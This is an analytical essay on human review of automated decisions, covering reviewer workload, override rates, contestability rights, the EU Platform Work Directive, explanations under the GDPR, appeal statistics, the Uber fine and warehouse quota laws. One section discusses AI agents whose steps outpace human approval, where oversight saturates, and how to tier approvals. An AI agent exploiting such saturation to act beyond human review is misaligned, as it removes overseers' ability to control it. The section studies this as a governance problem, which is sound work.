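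A reviewer can improve on a good system by finding facts the machine lacks. If the machine had all the relevant facts, as it more or less does in a written test, an employer could fairly conclude that reviewers add nothing. But a picker's scan log doesn't show that a conveyor broke, and a reviewer who asks about it can correct a mistake that no improvement in the software would fix. The trials rarely test this kind of review, because researchers usually give the doctor and the machine the same case notes. The results do suggest that a reviewer who only looks at the same data again may add little.

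### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and, drawing on evidence of this sort, argued that they have two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Second, and as a result, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who has the last word. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and its supplier escape responsibility for the harm. If it could not promise a human reviewer, the agency might have had to defend the algorithm itself.

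Green's alternative would require an agency to justify an algorithm, show that the planned oversight works and win public approval before using it. If the benefits office promised that five people would check 600 drafts a day, it would first have to test those five on realistic drafts at three minutes each. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green's more recent remark that overseers are often "on a tight schedule", so a trial without the same time pressure would prove little about how well they catch errors on the job.

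One reply is that people's ability to oversee machines varies too much to support a general conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias differs by task, by interface and by how accountable people are for their decisions. West Point's cadets did better than the public, and most of the radiologists did badly. This variation weakens Green's first claim but supports his proposal, since an agency can't assume that its reviewers will resemble the cadets and has good reason to test them.

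Defenders of oversight rules can also argue that a weak reviewer is better than none. Five overworked officials who catch six bad drafts a day spare six claimants, and Robodebt shows what can happen when a government takes its officers out of the process. The strength of this argument depends on what the agency would do without reviewers. Removing them only makes things worse if the agency would run the software anyway. But if the promise of review persuades ministers to buy the software, the 24 bad drafts that the officials miss are partly a result of that promise.

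Public approval is no guarantee either. Ministers backed Robodebt's savings, which were included in a published budget. But Green's procedure would have required the department to justify averaging people's income before it sent any letters. The government lawyers' warning would have made that hard.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI that writes, defends and tests software, Ghanem (2026) argues that people should have a narrower role than overseeing everything. Ghanem would let machines do some of the checking, provided they don't fail in the same places as the system they check. A conventional program that applies fixed rules may catch errors that a second AI model would share with the first. People would keep three tasks: deciding what the system should do, answering for the results, and stopping it. If a benefits office divided the work this way, a simple program could recalculate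 every payment while officials decided what counts as income. The program could not tell whether a claimant's explanation was true, so officials would still need to review some cases individually.

A bolder objection is that nominal review does no harm if the machine makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito replies that the number of mistakes matters as well as the rate. If better software cuts the error rate from 5 to 2 per cent, and the office then uses it for 1,800 cases a day instead of 600, the daily total of bad drafts rises from 30 to 36. But if people had previously decided the other 1,200 cases and got more than 2 per cent of them wrong, there would be fewer mistakes overall. Naito's reply is strongest where automation creates new decisions, as Cigna's bulk refusals did.

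### Remedies for weak review

The best-tested way to make reviewers more careful is to have them judge a case before they see the machine's answer. In Green and Chen's experiment, seeing the algorithm's estimate closed 46 per cent of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm when people assessed defendants, and 68 per cent when they assessed borrowers. Writing down their own estimate first raised this to 60 and 82 per cent. It also greatly reduced the difference in how people treated black and white defendants. *Trusting the Tool* likewise reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance. It also reports that explanations from the machine help mainly when checking its answer is easier than doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase over-reliance.

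The gains in accuracy were modest, and the method is slow because the reviewer has to do the whole job. With 1,800 minutes a day, the benefits office could use it on a random tenth of its cases. Those 60 would take 720 minutes and leave two minutes for each of the others. The office could still learn from the sample how often an independent person disagrees with the software. Ghanem points out that someone who reads the software's result first is no longer independent of it.

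An office can also plant errors, as the managers of Taylor's ball-bearing factory did with batches of known defects. If a manager slips 40 wrong drafts into a month's work and reviewers catch 30, their estimated catch rate is 75 per cent, give or take about 13 points. The office must make sure that no planted draft reaches a claimant. It is better to use the result to judge the workload than to punish individuals, because reviewers who feared punishment would start looking for the fakes.

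Reviewers can seem better at catching errors than they are if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Suppose half of the claims are simple and half are complicated. The software gets 1 per cent of the simple ones wrong and 9 per cent of the complicated ones. Reviewers miss 10 per cent of the errors in simple claims and 50 per cent of those in complicated claims. If the manager plants errors evenly across the two kinds, reviewers will miss 30 per cent of them. But in 1,000 claims the software makes 50 real errors, 45 of them in complicated claims, and reviewers miss about 23, or 46 per cent. Ghanem suggests dividing the miss rate for real errors by the rate for planted ones, which gives about 1.5 here. A ratio above 1 means that reviewers tend to do worse on the kinds of claims that the software tends to get wrong.

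A minimum review time would prevent reviewers from signing a refusal after 1.2 seconds. Software can easily enforce it by disabling the approval button for three minutes, but reviewers can just as easily do something else while they wait. The patent study supports giving people more time but did not test a compulsory wait. Unless the office also hires staff, a 12-minute minimum would add 450 cases to the queue every day, or 9,000 in 20 working days. That delay might be justified for decisions to cut off someone's income, as long as payments continue in the meantime. New claimants, however, would face long waits instead of wrong refusals.

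Smaller caseloads have the strongest evidence from real offices, in Huang's study and the Israeli and patent studies. Frakes and Wasserman have proposed giving patent examiners more time and limiting repeat applications for the same invention. Smaller caseloads cost more, but the benefits office could reduce the cost by reviewing only the drafts that would hurt someone. If 400 of the 600 drafts are approvals, reviewing the 200 refusals would take 2,400 minutes, which requires seven reviewers instead of 20. Some wrong approvals would get through, so the office would need an occasional audit to see how many.

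Hiring reviewers may not keep pace where AI lets people submit more work. Naito calculates that if the work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Japan received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito would therefore limit how much enters review by scoring submissions on things a computer can count, such as pages and claims, and making those above a cap wait. This suits a patent office better than a benefits office, where the number of claimants has a natural limit and someone may lose their home because of the wait.

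### What an override rate can show

Publishing the override rate would take almost no extra work, because the software already records each rejection. It would reveal a sudden change in the rate, or a reviewer who never disagrees with the machine when colleagues with similar cases often do. But the rate alone doesn't show how good the reviewers or the machine are. In each row of the table, reviewers look at 600 drafts and reject 30, an override rate of 5 per cent. Each rejection reverses the draft.

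| Machine's error rate | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts rejected | Right drafts rejected | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 5 | 25 | 26 |
| 5% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 6 |
| 20% | 120 | 30 | 0 | 90 |

In the first row, the reviewers catch nearly every mistake but also overturn 25 good decisions, and the office would have done better without the reviewers. In the second, they do an excellent job. In the third, every override is correct, but three-quarters of the machine's mistakes get through. A newspaper that had only the override rate could not tell these offices apart.

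A high override rate is no more informative than a low one. The judges in Kentucky and Virginia overrode many recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping, but their overrides may still have been wrong. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, because a reviewer who has to reject 5 per cent of 600 drafts can pick the 30 that are quickest to write up.

The missing figure is hard to get because an office normally sees only the mistakes that someone catches. In Naito's notation, if *p* is the machine's error rate and *d* is the share of errors that reviewers detect, the office learns of V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). When reviewers get busier and *d* falls, the office records fewer errors and may believe that the software has improved. With 30 bad drafts a day, a fall in *d* from 80 to 20 per cent would cut the recorded errors from 24 to six.

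To estimate the error rate, *p*, the office has to take a random sample that includes drafts its reviewers accepted, and have experienced people decide those cases from scratch without seeing the earlier answers. Re-examining 400 cases at 12 minutes each takes 80 hours, or two weeks' work for one person, which is little for an office that makes 600 decisions a day. If 20 of the 400 are wrong, the error rate is about 5 per cent, probably between 3 and 7. The published override rate would then be meaningful, because it could be compared with the error rate.

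### Agents that act faster than people can approve

All of this assumes that cases arrive one at a time and wait for a reviewer. That assumption fits AI agents badly. An agent is a system in which a language model plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. One agent may take hundreds of steps in the time a person needs to understand a few, and agents can also assign work to each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures.

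In the inequality, *V* is now the number of steps. Adding computers can increase it, but increasing *C* still requires more people. If an agent asks for approval every ten seconds and each request takes a minute to understand, one person can properly check a sixth of the requests. An agent that waits for every answer loses most of its speed, and whoever bought it for its speed will want faster approvals.

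Organisations can ask for fewer approvals and choose them better. Ghanem would base a system's freedom on how serious, reversible and urgent an action is, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether an adversary might interfere. An agent could then edit draft files freely but need a person's consent to delete the originals or send a payment. This keeps *V* small enough for real review, provided that someone has classified the actions correctly and that a series of harmless-looking steps does not add up to a harmful one. For the remaining steps, people can set limits in advance and keep the power to stop the system, but they can use that power only if they notice the trouble in time to act.

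## The right to contest an automated decision

When reviewers miss a mistake, the person it harms may be the only one who can notice it. For example, a warehouse picker knows that the conveyor broke, and a benefits claimant knows which month she lost her job. *Contestability* is the extent to which people affected by a decision can learn of it, dispute it and have it corrected.

Suppose a delivery app suspends a courier because its software suspects her of faking deliveries after she scanned two parcels 300 metres from their addresses. She can contest the suspension only if she can reply that tall buildings interfere with her phone's location signal, and if someone must lift the suspension when she is right. Explanation, human review and compensation do not guarantee this. The company might explain the suspension without giving her a way to reply, have an employee check it before it takes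 effect without telling her, or pay her €500 a year later but leave the suspicion of fraud on her record.

### What a challenge needs

A successful challenge usually depends on seven steps:

1. *Notice*: the courier learns that the company has made a decision about her and that software played a part.
2. *Reasons*: she learns what the decision rests on.
3. *Access to data*: she can see the records used against her.
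4. *A way to object*: she can send her side of the story to someone who has to answer.
5. *An independent decider*: the person who judges her objection has no stake in the original decision.
6. *Correction*: if she is right, the company restores her account and removes the suspicion from her record.
7. *Change to the system*: the company fixes whatever caused the mistake.

One missing step can make the others useless. If a platform moves a freelancer down its search results without telling her, she may notice only a slow month and never ask for reasons. A courier who doesn't know why her account was suspended may send proof of identity when the problem was her location. Many people who received Robodebt letters had notice, a reason and a way to reply, but they couldn't find payslips from years before. An objection has no effect if nobody answers it, and an appeals officer who can only recommend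 a correction may not get it made. If the company restores the courier's account without fixing the location check, the check may suspend her again the following week, along with everyone else who delivers to the same buildings.

Small weaknesses also compound. If each of the first six steps works for 80 per cent of the people who reach it, only about 26 per cent of people wronged by a decision will get it corrected (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). An office could truthfully report that each step works for most people who reach it, even though the whole procedure fails about three-quarters of the people wronged.

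### Disputing the result or the metric

The picker who scanned 75 items an hour against a quota of 90 could dispute the data by saying that the scanner missed some items. She could accept the count but dispute how the firm applied the quota to her, because the conveyor was broken. She could also dispute the target by saying that 90 is too fast for anyone to work safely, or the metric by saying that speed is a bad reason to dismiss people at all. Most appeals officers have no power to consider the last two objections.

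Scholars disagree about how far a challenge to an automated decision should reach. In *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019), Marco Almada interprets the right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR as a means of contesting the decision. Almada argues for *contestability by design*, in which developers prepare for challenges from the start. For example, an employee handling a complaint can do little if the software kept no record of the data it used. This approach extends contestability to the system's design, although an individual decision still triggers each challenge.

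In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban treat contesting an automated decision as a matter of due process, the fair procedure that people are owed before they lose something important. They classify existing rights to contest by whether the law sets out a detailed procedure or a loose standard, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also a rule for judging who is right. Under American credit-card law, for example, a customer has 60 days to dispute a billing error, and the card company must settle the dispute within two billing cycles. The GDPR mentions a right to contest but doesn't describe the procedure. Credit-card law also gives the customer a rule to rely on, which is that she doesn't owe money for goods that never arrived. A warehouse picker with only a procedural right may get a hearing, but has no such rule to rely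 on if the manager then upholds the original figure.

Kars Alfrink and colleagues, who are design researchers, go furthest in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), which draws on earlier literature to propose five features for a system and six practices for its developers. The features include explanations, requests for human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. One of the practices is an *agonistic* approach to development, which takes from political theory the idea that disagreement is legitimate and lasting. Under this approach, warehouse pickers could dispute what the firm measures while it is still choosing the measures, and continue to dispute them afterwards. A synthesis of literature cannot show that systems built this way correct more mistakes.

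An Italian case shows why it matters whether people can challenge a rule itself or only its application to them. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that in 2020 a Bologna court ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A sick rider who challenged only the rule's application would have lost, because the system had correctly recorded the missed shift. The fault was in the rule, which counted all absences alike. Robodebt had the same problem, since someone who found her payslips could have her own debt cancelled while the department went on averaging other people's incomes.

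There are good reasons not to let every appeals officer set a quota aside. Two pickers with the same record could get different answers depending on who heard their appeals, and the firm would be setting its policy one complaint at a time. The officer also wouldn't hear from the customers or colleagues whom a lower quota would affect. It seems better to limit individual appeals to the data and how it was applied, and to give groups of workers or claimants a separate way to dispute the metric. The two processes should be connected, so that if 30 pickers in a month successfully blame the same conveyor, someone has to reconsider the formula as well as cancel the warnings.

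### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, has the most detailed rules of this kind for workers. It applies to companies that use automated systems to organise paid work through a website or app, wherever they are based, if the work is done in the EU. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms. The chapter on algorithmic management covers the self-employed as well as employees. It doesn't cover pickers who are ordinary warehouse employees, though the planned Quality Jobs Act may affect their workplaces.

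The directive covers decisions that software "supports" as well as those it takes, so most of its duties, unlike those in Article 22 of the GDPR, don't depend on whether a decision is solely automated. The main duties are these:

| Subject | What the platform must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 9) | describe its systems, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending accounts | by the first working day, before changes that affect working conditions, and on request |
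| Suspension or termination (Article 10) | have a human being take the decision | in every case |
| Explanation (Article 11) | explain a decision orally or in writing, and provide a contact person with the authority to discuss it | without undue delay |
| Written reasons (Article 11) | give reasons for suspensions, refusals of pay and other serious decisions | by the day the decision takes effect |
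| Review (Article 11) | answer a request for review precisely and in writing | within two weeks of the request |
| Correction (Article 11) | reverse a decision that infringes the worker's rights, or pay compensation if that is impossible | within two weeks of the decision |
| Evaluation (Article 10) | assess the effect of such decisions, with workers' representatives | at least every two years |

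The rules for platforms include most of the seven steps. Workers can take their data, including ratings, with them, and the platform must provide free tools for this. If a decision infringes someone's rights, the platform must also act to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

The deadlines for review and correction can conflict. Suppose an app suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March. The company has until 24 March to reply. But read literally, Article 11 requires it to correct an unlawful suspension within two weeks of the original decision, which means by 15 March, nine days before the reply is due. A company that waits for its reviewer could miss the deadline for correction. The article also doesn't pause the suspension during the review. A courier who earns €80 a day and works five days a week would lose €800 in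 two weeks. The article requires compensation only when correction is impossible, though courts could still award it under the directive's general right to redress.

Article 11 also doesn't require an independent reviewer. The platform reviews its own decision, and nothing in the article prevents an employee involved in the decision from reviewing it. The directive protects reviewers from dismissal, which helps a little. Independent review comes later, under Article 18, which requires countries to provide "timely, effective and impartial dispute resolution". Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, even if it is confidential. If a worker presents facts suggesting that a platform dismissed her for using her rights under the directive, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason.

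Article 11 doesn't apply to "business users", people who sell goods or services to consumers through an online marketplace in a professional capacity. An earlier EU regulation gives them a separate right to reasons and a complaints procedure. Some freelancers may therefore have to find out whether they count as business users before they know how to complain. The rule that a human must decide on suspensions covers business users too.

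A worker can also get a correction only if the decision infringed her rights. The courier whose phone sent the wrong location could probably argue that the company infringed her rights by using inaccurate data about her. A rider who thinks the company gives too much weight to speed may have no individual right to rely on. The company has to inform and consult workers' representatives about major changes to the systems, but that process is separate from an appeal.

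These rights are still unavailable to most of the people they were written for. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only four of the 27 (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) did so in time. Haász (2026) reports this count from the news site EUobserver in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, of Human Rights Watch, had counted three countries the day before the deadline, leaving out Lithuania. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law.

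A directive is addressed to governments, so a courier in Germany generally cannot sue a private company under it until Germany passes a law to implement it. German courts should still interpret existing law to fit the directive where they can, and the GDPR applies in the meantime. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that on the day of the deadline the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can also take them to court, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistleblowers late. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws, though the gig work directive forbids governments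 from using it to justify reducing protection.

### Explanations under the AI Act and the GDPR

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides only one of the seven steps, an explanation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them, and of the main elements of that decision. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's own view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be solely automated, so a claimant could use this right even if an official had signed the refusal. But the article gives no right to an appeal or a correction, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

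It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The EU postponed parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes, kept the general starting date of August 2026. Article 86 isn't in the postponed chapter, so on paper it already applies. However, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the rules that classify systems as high-risk for uses such as employment among those that start on 2 December 2027. Until then, an employer who refuses to explain a dismissal could argue that its software is not yet legally high-risk. The employee could reply that the list of high-risk uses has been public since 2024 and that lawmakers chose not to postpone the right to an explanation.

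The GDPR gives a firmer right to an explanation as a result of a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because they had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but it had never been clear how much information that required.

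In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a company making an automated decision about someone must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. A complicated formula is not enough, and neither is a description of every step in the calculation, because most people would understand neither. The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result. It linked the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, since people cannot effectively contest a decision they don't understand.

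Such an explanation can be short and still useful. For example, a company that requires a credit score of 60 might tell a customer that she scored 52 but would have scored 62 without a missed payment recorded in March. If the payment belongs to someone else with the same name, she knows exactly what to dispute. If the record is right but she thinks one missed payment should not cost ten points, she has learned the rule, but the explanation gives her no grounds for overturning it. Such explanations are therefore much better suited to disputing data than a metric.

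Some complex models are hard to explain because changing one input may matter only in combination with other changes. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends that companies admit when they can't describe a parameter plainly, explain how they test the system, and show pairs of similar cases with different results. It also recommends that they keep a public register of the algorithms they use to manage workers, listing the importance of each input and the authority of the staff who check the results. A union could use the register to question a metric before anyone lost a job because of it.

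### How often appeals succeed

Some of the best data on appeals comes from American health insurance. KFF reported that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused about 4.1 million requests for prior authorization in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those. That is about 380,000 successful appeals, or 9.3 per cent of all refusals.

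It is tempting to conclude that four out of five refusals were wrong. The figures don't show this, because people choose which refusals to appeal. If *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal, *s* the share of appeals that succeed and *u* the share of the other refusals that would also have been reversed, then the share of all refusals that an appeal would overturn is

a × s + (1 − a) × u

The insurers' figures supply *a* and *s* but say nothing about *u*. The answer depends almost entirely on the missing number.

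| Share of unappealed refusals that would be reversed (*u*) | Share of all refusals that would be reversed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 80.7% (the same as for appeals) | 81% |
| 100% | 98% |

The value of *u* could plausibly be low or high. Doctors probably appeal mainly when they think they will win, which would leave the weaker cases unappealed. But people who are very ill, or who don't know they can appeal, may give up however strong their case is. A reversal also doesn't prove that the insurer was wrong at the time, since an appeal often brings in medical records missing from the original request.

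Examining a random sample of refusals avoids the first of these problems. Inspectors at the US Department of Health and Human Services did this for 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers, using refusals from one week in June 2019. They concluded in a 2022 report that 13 per cent of the refused prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80 per cent, but the refusals were from an earlier year and the inspectors asked a stricter question than whether an appeal would succeed. Even so, if 13 per cent of the 4.1 million refusals in 2024 were wrong, there would have been about 530,000 mistakes, more than the total number of appeals.

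Human Rights Watch's survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, uses a more informative denominator because it includes everyone deactivated, even people who never appealed. Nearly a third of the workers said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. If the answers are accurate, the workers who were cleared had lost access without good cause, and some of those who were never cleared may have been innocent too. However, the survey relies on self-reports, and workers with a grievance may have been more willing to answer.

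The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms, including social media companies, to tell users why they removed a post or closed an account, and to offer a free complaints procedure in which software alone may not decide the outcome. The European Commission has reported that users have challenged about 165 million decisions since 2024 and that platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or 30 per cent. Platforms make billions of such decisions every year, so the challenged ones are a small and unrepresentative share.

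Users can also take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. In the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and according to the Commission they overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, reported overturning platforms in about three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. But that figure includes default decisions, in which the platform lost because it had not supplied the disputed post. Those decisions don't show that the platform had moderated the post wrongly. The bodies' rulings also don't bind the platforms, so a user may win and never see the post restored.

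Without a random sample of all decisions, the success rate of appeals is as poor a measure of accuracy as an override rate. It can still be a sign of problems in the appeals process. If nearly every appeal succeeds, appealing may be so difficult that only people with overwhelming cases try.

### The objections, and collective complaints

Appeals take longer than ordinary decisions because someone has to answer a particular argument. The benefits office whose software drafts 600 decisions a day would send out about 200 refusals. If 12 per cent of those claimants appealed and each appeal took 90 minutes, the office would need 36 hours of work a day, or six full-time officers at six hours each. It would need only one more person, seven reviewers in all, to check all 200 refusals properly beforehand. This suggests that an office should do more checking before it refuses people, at least where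 the checking would prevent many of the appeals. Otherwise, it spends much of the money it saved on checking to handle appeals. If wrongly refused claimants don't appeal, the office keeps that money and they go without benefits they were due.

Gaming is a more serious worry for some systems than for others. A fraudster who learns that the software flags claims above $900 can claim $890. A company might reasonably describe its fraud checks only in general terms in public and give details only to someone it has accused. Gaming matters less when the metric is close to the goal. If a driver learns that harsh braking lowers her score and brakes more gently, her passengers benefit and the company loses nothing. People can also abuse the appeals process by filing many hopeless complaints. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, the processing of complaints from users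 who frequently submit plainly unfounded ones.

Companies that sell scores often argue that explaining them would expose trade secrets. The argument had some success in Austria, where the law generally denied access to information if disclosure would endanger a company's secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court of Justice rejected this blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an answer would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. Privacy International similarly suggests that collective agreements give workers' representatives access to information, in confidence where necessary. These arrangements protect a company's formula from its competitors, but the person affected may have to trust a judge or representative who has seen evidence she has not.

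The hardest objection to a right to contest, raised by people who sympathise with those harmed, is that it puts the work of finding mistakes on people who have just lost their income or been refused medical care. People with time, education and a lawyer will use it more than others, and a company can cite an unused procedure as proof that nobody is dissatisfied. Some of this burden can be removed. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. A benefits office can keep paying while it considers an objection, and can search for everyone else affected by a mistake that one claimant has proved.

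People can also complain together, which spreads the work and makes patterns visible. The largest case so far, against Uber, began in 2020, when the French regulator, CNIL, received a collective complaint from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The group represented 171 French drivers, and the case passed to the Dutch data protection authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that, without any human involvement, Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some with persistently low ratings. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about this.

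A driver acting alone could hardly have shown that no human was involved in the decision. According to *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), a press release from the Swiss association PersonalData.IO, the case grew out of the association's work helping people retrieve the data that apps hold about them. Once many drivers could compare their records, the question shifted from whether Uber had misjudged one driver to whether its way of removing drivers was lawful.

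Uber disputes the findings and has appealed. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent removals, and that its policies include human review and a chance to object. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes temporary suspensions, which also cost drivers income. But Uber has a point that the size of the fine does not measure how many people the company harmed, because the authority based it on worldwide turnover.

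The Dutch authority says that Uber has stopped the practices, so the complaint seems to have achieved the seventh step, a change to the system. It did much less to make up for the drivers' losses. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, the decision came six years after the complaint, and the fine goes to the state. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation. The Platform Work Directive should make such cases easier, because it lets workers' representatives and other organisations with a legitimate interest go to court on workers' behalf. Consumer organisations have also been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since July 2026. Both routes still require someone with the money, data and patience to pursue a case for years. A driver who needs to pay this month's rent would gain more from a competent answer within two weeks.

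## Limits on the targets themselves, and a say in setting them

A picker who meets her quota of 90 items an hour by skipping breaks never gets a warning, so there is no decision for her manager to review or for her to appeal, even if the pace is slowly injuring her. Review and appeal depend on a decision about one person. A limit on the quota also protects workers who meet it, because the limit applies when the firm sets the pace for everyone. Review is still necessary because the people who set the limit can't predict problems such as conveyor breakdowns.

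### California's warehouse quota law

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 701* (2021), in force since January 2022, was the first American state law of this kind. It covers employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, counting agency staff whose pay, hours or conditions the employer controls. These employers must give each employee a written description of every quota and the possible penalties for missing it. They may not punish anyone for missing an undisclosed quota, or enforce a quota that prevents people from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet (including a reasonable time to walk there) or following health and safety law.

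According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, a quota can prevent breaks directly, by requiring staff to be productive during every working minute, or indirectly, by being so high that anyone who takes the breaks will miss it. Suppose a firm requires 720 items in eight hours, and a picker spends half an hour of that time on rest breaks and trips to the toilet. She then has to pick 96 items an hour in the remaining seven and a half hours. If she can sustain at most 90, she will finish 675 items and miss the quota, while a colleague who can sustain 100 will finish 750. The statute doesn't specify whose pace counts. Read literally, it protects each employee separately, so the same quota might be unlawful for the first picker and lawful for the second.

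The law also requires employers to count time spent following safety rules as productive time. If those rules require two people to lift a heavy box, a picker must get credit for the minutes she spends waiting for help.

But the law sets no maximum speed. In its opening findings, the legislature worried that employers raise quotas to recover the cost of a higher minimum wage, but none of the law's binding sections forbids this. At $16 an hour and 80 items an hour, labour costs 20 cents an item. If the wage rises to $18 and the quota to 90, the cost per item stays the same.

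In California, an employee who believes a quota made her miss a break or violate a safety rule can ask for a description of her quotas and her own speed data for the last 90 days. The employer has 21 days to reply. If it punishes her within 90 days of her first such request that year, or of a complaint about a quota, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. French courts faulted Amazon for keeping detailed scanner records for 31 days. Shorter storage gives workers more privacy, but a Californian picker may need three months of such records to prove her case.

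The law also requires state safety or workers' compensation officials to tell the Labor Commissioner when a workplace or employer has an injury rate at least 1.5 times the industry average. The Commissioner then decides whether to investigate. The Senate committee calculated that Amazon's national rate in 2023 was below that threshold, though an individual warehouse could exceed it.

### Whether a comparison with colleagues is a quota

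In May 2024 California's Labor Commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, fined Amazon $5,901,700 for failing to give workers written quotas at two warehouses in the south of the state. The fine was $100 per violation, and 404 Media reports 46,697 violations at one warehouse and 12,320 at the other. García-Brower said that Amazon's system of comparing workers with each other was exactly what the law was meant to prevent. Amazon appealed. In Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws* (2024), a spokesperson repeats the company's position that it has no fixed quotas, and adds that workers can check their figures at digital kiosks. Carrie Stone, who worked at one of the warehouses, received a written warning for missing her rate by one point. She said, "I didn't even know what the target was" (Athrappully 2024).

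Such a standard is hard to describe in writing beforehand. If a firm disciplines the slowest 5 per cent, nobody knows what speed is safe until everyone has finished the week. Aarti Chandan, a lawyer for employers, told Bloomberg Law that notice is "tricky" when the expected level may change from day to day. A firm could solve this by using last week's results to set a figure for the coming week and posting it on Monday, so that pickers would at least know what they had to do.

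Comparing workers with one another can discourage breaks even when no manager has set a target. Suppose 400 pickers work eight-hour shifts at 90 items an hour. The 360 who skip their half-hour of breaks finish 720 items each, and the 40 who take it finish 675. The slowest 5 per cent will be 20 people who took their breaks. If everyone took breaks, nobody would fall behind by doing so. This looks like the kind of indirect obstacle the department describes, but a regulator would need everyone's records to detect it.

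The definition of a quota leaves another loophole because it covers only standards that apply within a period of one shift or less. An employer might therefore argue that a target of 3,600 items per 40-hour week is not a quota. A regulator could answer that the target still requires an average speed of 90 items an hour, regardless of the period over which the firm measures it.

Athrappully reports that by June 2024 the commissioner had fined five entities a total of $7.8 million under the law, all for failing to provide written descriptions. Amazon's fines made up about three-quarters of that total. According to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*, officials had contacted more than 1,000 employers and given violators a chance to comply, but García-Brower said that Amazon "declined to engage".

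These fines enforced the duty to disclose quotas but did not test the ban on excessive ones. Disclosure is much easier to enforce, because an inspector can ask for the document. To show that a quota makes people skip breaks or work unsafely, the state needs evidence of how fast they can reasonably work. Washington's labour department failed to prove something similar against Amazon under ordinary safety law. A written quota helps a picker plan her day and lets a union compare warehouses, but disclosing a quota of 96 items an hour does not lower it.

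### Other states and the missing evidence

New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon had passed similar laws by July 2024. New York's law applies to warehouses of the same size as California's. Lawmakers had raised its threshold for companies with several sites from 500 employees to 1,000, and had exempted delivery drivers. But employees in New York can ask about their quotas at any time, whereas in California they must first believe that a quota has made them miss a break or violate a safety rule (Insurance Journal, 2023).

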